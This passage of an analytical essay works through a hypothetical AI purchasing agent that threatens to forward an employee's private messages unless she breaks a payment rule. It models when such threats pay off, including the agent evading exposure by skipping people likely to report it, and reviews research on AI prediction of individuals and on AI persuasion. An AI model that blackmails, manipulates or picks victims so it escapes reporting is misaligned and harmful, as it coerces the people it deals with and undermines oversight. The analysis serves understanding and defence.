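|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| She thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent will forward the messages even if she complies | 35 | 50 | 70% |
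| Breaking the rule would cost her the job | 60 | 50 | 120% |
| She has already told her manager about the messages | 20 | 10 | 200% |

A critical risk above 100% means Ruth should refuse even if she is certain the agent will punish her. A rule with severe penalties for compliance protects her by committing her to refuse, since complying would be worse for her than anything the agent can do. If the software makes compliance impossible, she has no decision to make.

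To predict Ruth's answer, the agent has to estimate four quantities: R, C, P and what she believes about the agent. Ellsberg thought successful blackmail was an art, outside the scope of logic, because such estimates are subjective. An AI system might estimate them better than a human blackmailer. Even so, Ruth's answer could easily change if she is close to her critical risk. If she thinks the chance of punishment is 45% and her critical risk is 40%, one reassuring word from a colleague could be enough.

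Ellsberg made a similar point about deterring nuclear attack. A calculation may show that deterrence should hold, but the estimates may be wrong, circumstances may change, or somebody may act on impulse. He therefore judged how reliable deterrence was by how much worse attacking would be than not attacking. By the same reasoning, a blackmailer could count on Ruth to comply only if complying was much better for her than refusing.

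### What a report costs the other side

Ruth can refuse, and she can also expose the agent by showing its message to someone who can act on it. The possibility of exposure makes even a threat that takes little effort to make risky for the agent.

Let p be the chance that a person complies and G what the other side gains if she does. Let q be the chance that she reports the approach and L the loss that a report causes. An approach is worth making, on average, only if

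pG > qL.

Suppose 90% of people comply (p = 0.9), with a gain G of 1 each time, and 2% report the approach (q = 0.02), with a loss L of 50 each time. The expected gain is 0.9 and the expected loss is 1.0, so each approach loses 0.1 on average, even though most people comply.

Better persuasion would hardly help here. If everybody complied and 2% still reported the approach, the gain would only equal the loss.

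The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, over 50 independent approaches, and about 87% over 100. In 50 approaches, the operator can expect 45 people to comply and one to report, for an average total of 45 − 50 = −5. Stopping after the first report still leaves the average negative, because each approach made loses 0.1 on average. But in about 36% of runs of 50 approaches, nobody reports and the operator comes out roughly 45 ahead, so an operator who likes risk may still try.

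The claim that better persuasion hardly helps depends on compliance and reporting being unrelated. Suppose instead that one in five people who refuse reports the approach, and nobody who complies does. With 90% compliance, q is again 2%. If compliance rises to 95%, q falls to 1%, and each approach earns 0.45 on average. The break-even point is about 91% compliance. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people who complied can later realise what happened and report it.

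Someone who has complied can't easily make a binding promise to keep quiet. Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both may want a promise of silence to be binding but find no way to make it so. The agent would have the same problem with Ruth, because she could release the payment and report it the next day.

### What weakens the deterrent

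Small changes in these assumptions can make an approach profitable. In the table below, everything not mentioned stays as in the original example.

| Change | Expected gain | Expected loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Everyone complies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The agent avoids half of the likely reporters | 0.90 | 0.53 | +0.37 |
| Others believe only half of the reports | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
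| A report costs 10 instead of 50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |

The row about likely reporters assumes that 10 people in 100 each have a 20% chance of reporting and the other 90 never do. If the agent identifies five of the ten and leaves them alone, it can expect one report from the remaining 95 people, which lowers q from 2% to about 1.05%.

The forecast doesn't need to be very accurate for this to work. If the agent wrongly skips someone who would never have reported it, it loses an expected gain of only 0.9. If it approaches one of the likely reporters, it faces an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10. It is therefore better off skipping several harmless people than approaching one likely reporter, as long as it has plenty of others to choose from. An agent that needs Ruth in particular can't do this. A firm can also make selection less useful by having software log and check messages, so that exposure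 depends less on who receives them.

Anonymity reduces L because nobody knows whom to punish. Some loss remains because a report can still warn other people and make them less likely to comply. If 40 of the 50 points come from penalties and 10 from this warning, full anonymity reduces L to 10, as in the last row.

Disbelief weakens the threat of exposure. If others believe a report with probability b, the condition becomes pG > qbL. In the original example, an approach breaks even when b is 90% and has a positive expected gain when b is any lower. People who expect nobody to believe them may not report at all, which also lowers q. Reports of text conversations are easier to believe because the person usually has a written record to show.

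L may also be small because an operator with few assets and no reputation has little to lose, regardless of the law. But a company that sells a widely used AI model may have a lot to lose. Reporting a human fraudster might stop one person, while a single report about a model could lead its developer to change the system for every customer.

An AI system might also give no weight to L, for example if its developers trained it to maximise compliance and never penalised it for reports. We could then use the inequality to judge whether its operator should want it to make an approach, but not to predict whether it would make one. Schelling noted that the threat of mutual destruction can't deter a human opponent who is too unintelligent to understand it. A highly capable AI system could be just as hard to deter if its objective leaves out the loss.

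Exposure can still help against such a system. If each person it approaches has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 people will, and the operator or the authorities can then shut it down. But this does not protect the people it approached before the report.

### Ruth's report and the agent's disclosure

The agent can also threaten to reveal Ruth's secrets by forwarding her messages from March. That threat makes refusing less attractive to Ruth, while her threat to report the agent's conduct makes approaching her less attractive to the agent or its operator.

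Ruth's threat is usually easier to believe than the agent's. Schelling distinguished threats to do what one would want to do anyway from threats one would rather not carry out. Ruth may well want to report an attempt to blackmail her, so she doesn't have to commit herself to reporting it in advance. Once she has refused, the agent gains nothing from forwarding the messages, except perhaps a reputation for keeping its word, and forwarding them would draw attention to the blackmail.

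The agent can't threaten Ruth without giving her evidence of the threat. Schelling pointed out that publicity can prevent some threats if the person making them can't risk others hearing them. Ruth can therefore answer the agent's threat by threatening to report it.

But a victim with a secret may hurt herself by carrying out that threat. If reporting the agent means showing her manager the March messages, Ruth would bring about the exposure the agent threatened. Blackmail therefore tends to lower q among the people it works on. Ruth can avoid this problem by telling her manager about the messages first. She would still suffer some harm, but the agent would then have little left to disclose, and she could report it freely.

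The agent also has trouble making compliance attractive, because it would have to convince Ruth that it won't use the messages again. Files are easy to copy, and she has no good way to check that it has deleted every copy. The more she doubts its promise, the less she gains by complying and the higher her critical risk. Ruth could also commit blackmail herself by demanding money from the agent's operator in return for not reporting the attempt.

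## How well AI predicts what a particular person will do

The purchasing agent has to estimate how Ruth would respond to an offer and to a threat before choosing between them. Researchers test this kind of estimate by having a model forecast people's answers and comparing each forecast with what the person did. The score means little unless we know what information the model had and how well a much cruder forecast would have done.

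### Centaur and the next choice

The best-known system of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101. This collection contains transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In many of these experiments, a player repeatedly chooses between two or more slot machines and sees what each choice pays.

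The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of its training data. Before each choice, Centaur receives the experiment's instructions and all the person's earlier choices in the session, but no personal details such as age or personality. It then assigns a probability to each option. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose, averaged over all choices (the average negative log-likelihood). Lower scores are better, and giving each of two options a 50% chance would score 0.69.

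Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of specialised psychological models. As probabilities, these averages mean Centaur typically gave about 64% to the choice the person went on to make, Llama 56% and the specialised models 57%. Centaur also outperformed Llama in experiments that were not in its training data. In an experiment with three slot machines, for example, it scored 0.42 and Llama 0.62.

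The comparison with the specialised models somewhat favours Centaur, because Binz and colleagues fitted those models with one set of parameters for all participants. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately.

Much of the criticism is about whether Centaur explains the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That matters little for the purchasing agent, which only needs to predict what Ruth will do. How Centaur gets its results matters more. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the person's past choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when Xie and Zhu removed the task altogether, but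 in other tasks it did worse than those models once the choice history was removed.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried something similar on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of choices, it outperformed them on two. Its predictions were better with the full text, so it was using some of that text.

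Someone who has pressed the same button six times will probably press it again, and it is reasonable to base a forecast on that. But this requires seeing the person make several earlier choices in the same task, and the agent may never have seen Ruth decide whether to release a payment without a second signature.

An agent that plans several messages ahead has a further problem, because it must predict Ruth's first reply, then her next, with no real answers to correct it. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur this way on a game in which the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. People notice and switch, but Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs never. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved like people when it played another game by itself. When Namazova and colleagues ran that game, Centaur didn't reproduce people's tendency to explore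 more when they have more turns left.

### Simulated individuals

Another approach is to collect information about a person beforehand and have a language model use it to answer as that person would. In 2024, Park and colleagues did this for over 1,000 people, using transcripts of two-hour interviews. According to a later paper, their simulations reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy is the share of people's answers that the simulation matches, divided by the share that people repeat when asked again. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that matches 68% has a relative accuracy of 85%.

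Researchers often call such simulations digital twins. A 2025 project, Twin-2K-500, built them from over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Its twins were 72% accurate, or 88% in relative terms. But neither project's headline figure shows how much of the accuracy came from information about the individual.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. 1,784 people took part, and GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person's digital twin. The researchers calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's and the twin's answers, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 6,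 the accuracy is 0.83.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% sounds good until one sees that random answers get 63%. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the 14 demographic facts, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins tell people apart on the same question. (The model that knew nothing about anyone scores above zero here because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

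Correlation can improve even when accuracy does not. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only the demographics might predict 3 for both, while the full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. A bargainer that noticed the full twins were consistently one point too high could correct for it.

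The correlation was also low with models other than GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other set-ups, and the best correlation was 0.232. Centaur gave worse results than GPT as the underlying model.

Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Suppose nearly everyone answers about 80 to one question, 50 to a second and 20 to a third. If a model predicts those three numbers for everybody, its predictions will correlate almost perfectly with Ruth's answers, but they won't distinguish her from anyone else in accounts.

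The twins' mistakes also followed patterns that matter for a case like Ruth's. Their answers correlated less well with people's on questions where one answer looks more respectable, and whether to break a payment rule is surely such a question. The twins tended to give correct facts that their human counterparts didn't know, and to reason better. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

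### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

Suppose people's reservation values, the least they would accept, have a spread (standard deviation) of 10 points. A forecast that correlates with the true values at r accounts for r² of their variance, which is the square of the spread. The spread that remains around the forecast is therefore

remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − r²).

At r = 0.2, this is 10 × √0.96, or about 9.8 points. The last column of the table gives the chance that, of two random people, the one with the higher forecast also has the higher actual value, assuming that values and forecasts each follow a bell curve.

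| Correlation r | Remaining spread | Right order for two people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 90% |

The formula gives optimistic results because it assumes that any constant bias or exaggeration in the forecasts has already been corrected. Even so, at r = 0.2, an agent that wants 95% of people to accept has to offer each person about 16 points more than it predicts they need, which is about the same margin as it would need without individual forecasts. At r = 0.8, the margin is about 10 points.

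A weak forecast also doesn't help much when an agent has many possible targets and needs to find only a few it can be sure of. If the agent picks the 1% of people it expects to be most compliant, and the correlation between predicted and actual compliance is r = 0.2, only about seven in ten of them will be more compliant than average, compared with nearly all of them at r = 0.8.

A forecast for a group can be accurate even if it is poor for each member, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each forecast is off by about 9.8 points at random, the predicted average for 100 people will be off by about one point (9.8/√100).

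However, averaging doesn't cancel errors that all the forecasts share, and this limited the digital twins' accuracy even as a group. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by an average of 0.352 standard deviations, or 3.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Adding more twins wouldn't reduce this gap. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying about ten real people would give a similarly accurate estimate.

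A model may have to choose between predicting individuals accurately and reproducing how much they vary. Suppose it has the exact distribution of a group's answers, which typically fall 10 points from the average, but no information about the individuals. Predicting the average for everyone gives a typical error of 10 points, but the predictions don't vary at all. Drawing each prediction at random from the distribution reproduces the variation but raises the typical error to about 14 points (10 × √2).

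*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it scored 20 models on economic games, a personality survey and several other tasks. General-purpose models were better at predicting the group's average but understated how much people differ. Models specially trained on behavioural data kept more of the variety but were often worse at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, though the paper describes the benchmark as challenging for every model tested. Training on varied behavioural data could improve both kinds of score, so the trade-off isn't fixed for a model that has learned something about individuals.

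### Whether more information helps

Background details about a person, like the 500 survey answers, seem to do little to help a model predict what that person will do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected Psych-201, a successor to Centaur's training data with 208,021 participants. It includes details such as age, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where these were available. Adding them to the prompt changed the forecasts of individual choices by only −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One likely reason is that the transcripts already contain the person's earlier choices in the session, which may predict the next choice better than age does.

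The same study found that base models, which have only learned to continue text, predict people better than the assistants that companies make from them. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but they grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The chatbot that writes to Ruth may therefore predict her behavior slightly less accurately than the base model it came from. But a company could use a second model to make the forecasts. Centaur, which was trained further to predict people's choices, did so in new tasks better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations.

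*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the highest recent figure for simulated individuals. The study built simulated twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that follows the same households over many years, and tested them on 183 questions it had held back. The best of its many set-ups had an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.590.

If 0.590 measures how well the twins predict differences between people on the same question, their predictions would reduce a spread of 10 to about 8. If it compares different questions for the same person, it would be much less informative about individuals. The figure also isn't comparable with the mega-study's 0.197, because questions held back from a survey tend to resemble the other questions in it, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies. A firm with a long record of how Ruth has handled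 payments might be closer to the German case.

According to the subtitle of *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), richer personas (the descriptions of a person that the model receives) "fail to deliver individual fidelity". An item mean is the average answer to a question. The results from Psych-201 and the mega-study mostly support this sceptical view of personas. The German result suggests that whether richer personas help may depend on how closely the old questions resemble the new ones.

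### Forecasts during persuasion and bargaining

In most of these tests, nobody was trying to change the person's mind, but a persuader has to predict how someone will respond to a message they haven't read yet. Economists study this with persuasion games, in which a sender chooses what evidence to reveal and a receiver decides what to do. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bases its game on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, with the prosecution as the sender and a language model playing the court.

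Cheng and colleagues gave the model equations that describe how different people might change their minds. One of them, Grether's model, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of guilt afterwards = (strength of evidence)^β × (odds of guilt before)^α.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if he were innocent. Suppose a juror starts with a 20% belief in guilt (odds of 0.25) and hears evidence with a strength of 4. If α and β are both 1, she follows the laws of probability and moves to 50%. A juror with α = 1 and β = 0.5 underreacts to the evidence and moves only to 33%. A juror with α = 0.5 and β = 1 gives too little weight to her earlier doubts and moves to 67%.

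If the agent could work out Ruth's α and β from a few exchanges, it could estimate how far each argument would move her, but Cheng and colleagues haven't shown that it can work them out. Large models followed the equations when prompted, and training reduced small models' error by 26.5% on parameter values they hadn't been trained on. This error measures the distance from the equation's answer, not from a real juror's. Small models also became 2.5% to 12% more persuasive to an audience of language models when they were trained on varied receivers instead of only perfectly rational ones.

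In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with real people, who rated their agreement with a claim after every message. The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on a 100-point scale, and the 40 in the other ended about 44 points closer. The average for all 84 is about 23 points, which is a bad forecast for a typical member of either group.

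The two groups may be less distinct than they look, since this sorting method would also split a smooth range of people in two. But the people who moved a lot did so early and then partly drifted back, so an agent that could measure Ruth's opinion after its first message might soon be able to classify her. Moore and colleagues didn't test this, because they sorted people using the whole conversation.

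Moore and colleagues tested whether a simulator could predict a particular person's final beliefs. For one claim, 76 people also reported their beliefs on several related points. The researchers started each simulator with beliefs matching a real person's, then compared its final beliefs with that person's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.143 for a simulator that tracks connected beliefs and adjusts them after each argument, and about 0.145 for each of two ordinary LLM simulators. Using another person who had started with similar beliefs as the forecast gave an error of 0.151. The researchers call this a "pilot signal". Another person is an easy forecast to beat, because two people who start with similar beliefs can change differently. The average of several such people would be a harder test.

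Very different tactics can work best on simulators that look similar on this measure. Moore and colleagues compared five leading AI models with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Of the six, the repeater ranked second against one ordinary LLM simulator and first against the other, but last against the simulator that tracks beliefs. An agent that practiced on the wrong simulation of Ruth might therefore learn to keep repeating itself to her.

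A persuader might also be able to tell how a conversation is going without asking for ratings. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity as it processes text. They trained the probes on AI-written conversations and tested them on transcripts in which one person asks another to give to charity. These transcripts average 20 turns, and the probe was best at distinguishing donors from non-donors at turns 8, 10 and 12. People usually say whether they will give at around that point, so the probe was mostly detecting decisions they had just announced.

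One result is closer to a forecast. By turns 3 to 5, signs of low agreeableness or high neuroticism identified a large share of the people who would not donate, with few false alarms, but the opposite signs did not identify donors well. An agent looking for easy targets could still use this to avoid people who are unlikely to donate. However, GPT-4.1 wrote some of the unsuccessful conversations, and invented refusals may be easier to detect than real ones.

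Early behaviour also helps predict whether bargaining will fail. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019), pairs of people had to divide a sum of money before a deadline, and only one person in each pair knew the amount. A machine-learning model given data from the early bargaining predicted impasses about as well as one given the size of the sum, and combining both gave better forecasts than either alone. These models predict whether a pair will reach a deal, but they don't reveal the lowest offer either person would have accepted.

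### What passive forecasts leave out

Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision after two different messages, so a test can only show how she responded to the one the agent sent. Random assignment lets researchers compare the average effects of messages on groups, but not their effects on a particular person. A model may therefore predict compliance quite well without being good at choosing the message that would change someone's answer.

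The stakes in most of these tests were also low, whereas Ruth could lose her job. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which covers models trained on Centaur's data, notes that nobody has tested these models on outcomes more extreme than any in those experiments.

But an agent inside her firm might have information that no survey contains, such as how she handled the last ten urgent requests from purchasing. The evidence from Centaur suggests that past choices in the same situation are unusually useful for prediction. These tests don't show how accurate a forecast based on several years of someone's work email would be, and it could be much more accurate than a digital twin's.

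Finally, the people in these studies generally didn't know a model was predicting them, and they gained nothing by misleading it. The data don't include Scriven's contrary chooser, who wants to prove the forecast wrong, or the ordinary negotiator who pretends to need more than she does. If people learned that an agent was using their opening moves to estimate how little they would accept, many would start with tougher demands and concede later. A model trained on earlier, more candid bargainers would then predict too many impasses.

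## How far AI conversations move people in experiments

A persuader can be effective without predicting how anyone will reply, by arguing with everybody in much the same way and seeing who changes their mind. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure the effect of this approach, and their evidence is far stronger than the evidence on predicting individuals.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

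In the hardest test so far, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data, so they had less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten stances on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The partner was either an AI or a human who argued for the stance. In the control group, the partner was an AI that chatted about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of partner they had.

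The human persuaders ranged from ordinary to very good:

- 132 laypeople, recruited online.
- 87 laypeople who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament.
- 56 elite debaters, at world championship level. They chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and could win cash bonuses of £1,000.
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week ahead and also competed for prizes.

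Across the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. In direct comparisons, it raised agreement by 6.0 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points over the control group, and AI moved people almost twice as far.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that human persuaders of the same class typically differed by only about 0.7 points in how far they moved people, and no individual human did better than AI.

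The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, go over their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They also added a slowed-down AI that wrote about as much as a debater and took about as long to reply. (Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers had to reset the target every day to bring the average into line.)

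| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters tied with the AI when it was slowed to human writing speed. Coaching may have helped them a little, though the 6.0 and 4.1 figures come from separate experiments. Slowing the AI removed most of its lead over them, so its advantage seems to come from how much it can write rather than from rhetorical skill that humans lack.

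### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text works because it contains more facts, or things that look like facts. An automated checker counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed-down version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved people. Counting only the accurate claims lowered that to 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

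Listeners' ratings fit this account. People rated the slowed-down AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on enjoyment and on how understood they felt. They also found it more human.

The evidence that the number of claims drives persuasion is weaker than the evidence that how much the AI says does. Slowing the AI also changed its length and its number of claims, and the 89% is a correlation across 13 groups. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers put both in one model, but nobody randomly assigned people to hear more or fewer claims at a fixed length.

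The reason more claims would work also matters, but Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't determine it from their data. Each claim might add a bit of persuasion, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or a longer list might work because it is more likely to include the one argument a given listener cares about. If so, the purchasing agent wouldn't need to predict which of its arguments would sway Ruth if it could send all of them in under a second.

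But there may not be 37 claims to make about Ruth's payment. A persuader arguing about immigration or tax policy can draw on decades of statistics, while one arguing about a late supplier invoice has a contract clause, a delivery date and perhaps a few emails. An agent that ran out of true claims would have to invent more, and Ruth could check those against the file.

### A pound for Save the Children

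The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

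On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to the professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professionals comes from these two averages and describes them fairly.

The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more each. The 14.7 pence gap therefore doesn't mean that AI won over 15 more people in every 100. A charity would benefit from both increases, but Ruth can only release a payment or refuse it, so the 6-point increase is what mainly matters for an agent that needs her approval.

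### How many people an average shift wins over

The same problem is worse with opinion ratings. Suppose 100 people oppose a policy. Half rate it 20 out of 100 and half rate it 45, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. All three outcomes below have an average shift of 14 points, close to AI's average in the first two experiments.

| What the conversation does | Average shift | New supporters |
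|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by 14 | 14 | 50 |
| 28 of the people at 20 move up by 50, nobody else moves | 14 | 28 |
| All the people at 20 move up by 28, nobody else moves | 14 | 0 |

To estimate how many people it will win over, the agent needs the share who switch sides, such as the 48% of initial opponents whom AI converted. Some of the other 52% probably moved a long way without switching, and some of the converts may have been close to switching at the start.

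The 48% figure also somewhat overstates the AI's effect. People don't give exactly the same rating twice, and a group chosen for its low first ratings will tend to give higher ones the second time, even without persuasion. Comparing AI with the human persuaders removes most of this problem, since their listeners also rated the stance twice. In that comparison, AI's advantage was 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the group of human persuaders.

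### After five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

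AI's arguments thus kept about 14% of their effect. The researchers see this as evidence that people weren't simply telling them what they wanted to hear, because politeness shouldn't last ten months. That reasoning is sound for the effect that lasted, but weaker for the other 11 points, which could be real persuasion that wore off or could include some politeness.

Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated this time. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, but these results don't seem to come from searching the data for an impressive finding.

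How much the decay matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that wins someone over in May may have to do it again in November. The purchasing agent needs Ruth to agree only until the payment goes out. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, and an agent inside a firm could talk to Ruth every day.

### Voters who already had a side

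Preferences between presidential candidates are a better test of resistance than opinions about policy details, which are often held less firmly. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues conducted around three elections and published in Nature. Polskie Radio (2025) reports that the experiments had more than 6,000 participants in total across the United States, Canada and Poland.

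Over 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and about a third of that gain remained a month later. The effect was much smaller than AI's effect on British policy stances, but Vargiu and Nai point out that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

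The bots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. Someone who goes from 10 to 14 on such a scale probably still favours the same candidate. In Canada and Poland the bots shifted ratings by about ten points on average, and in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs the effects were also ten points or more.

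The pattern suggests that people are harder to move on questions they have argued about for years, though Lin and colleagues' experiments differed in more than how familiar the question was. Americans in late 2024 had heard nearly every argument about Trump, while probably few people in Massachusetts had a settled view on psychedelics. The comparison is mildly encouraging for Ruth, who already knows the second-signature rule and has presumably had to defend it before.

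Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants' views shifted even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Factual information was again among the strongest predictors of success. Bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims across countries and models, even though the researchers had instructed all the bots to be truthful.

### Signing without being convinced

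Most of this evidence concerns opinions rather than compliance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations that change people's minds also change their behaviour. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to get people to sign a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform, asylum seekers' right to work or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates.

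The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral conversation in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, but it barely changed people's views. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, which would be 1.5 points if people's ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points.

Because people either sign or don't, the average here does count people, up to a point:

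net effect = share who sign only because of the AI − share the AI puts off signing.

If the AI deterred nobody from signing in the second experiment, about 20 people in 100 signed because of it, and the other 80 made the same choice they would have made after a chat about recycling. If it deterred 5, about 25 signed because of it.

The researchers then compared their versions of the AI, which were 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The versions that shifted opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures, although they should have been if changing minds led to action. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

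These correlations don't rule out a moderate link. With only 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight data points the range around 0.18 is even wider. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, and so little variation makes a correlation harder to detect.

The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures. Getting people to plan when and how they would act worked better (21.2 points), as did leading them through growing verbal commitments (20.6). An AI that could mix all the strategies did best. So the many claims that gave AI its lead over the debaters may not be what gets people to act, at least when the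 claims are about the issue rather than what the action will achieve.

The most important finding about resistance is that the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported it beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as the difference between persuasion and mobilisation, and they report that it didn't arise because supporters had no room left on the rating scale.

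The AI was good at getting people to do something they already approved of but hadn't got round to. That's useful to a campaign, and it would be useful to a purchasing agent if Ruth were merely slow, but she objects. The people most like her in the petition experiments were those who disagreed with the cause, and the AI had a weaker effect on their behaviour.

### Advice with a hidden goal

Ruth knows the purchasing agent's goal. An agent that pretends to be on her side might do better. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested something like this with 233 people and GPT-4o.

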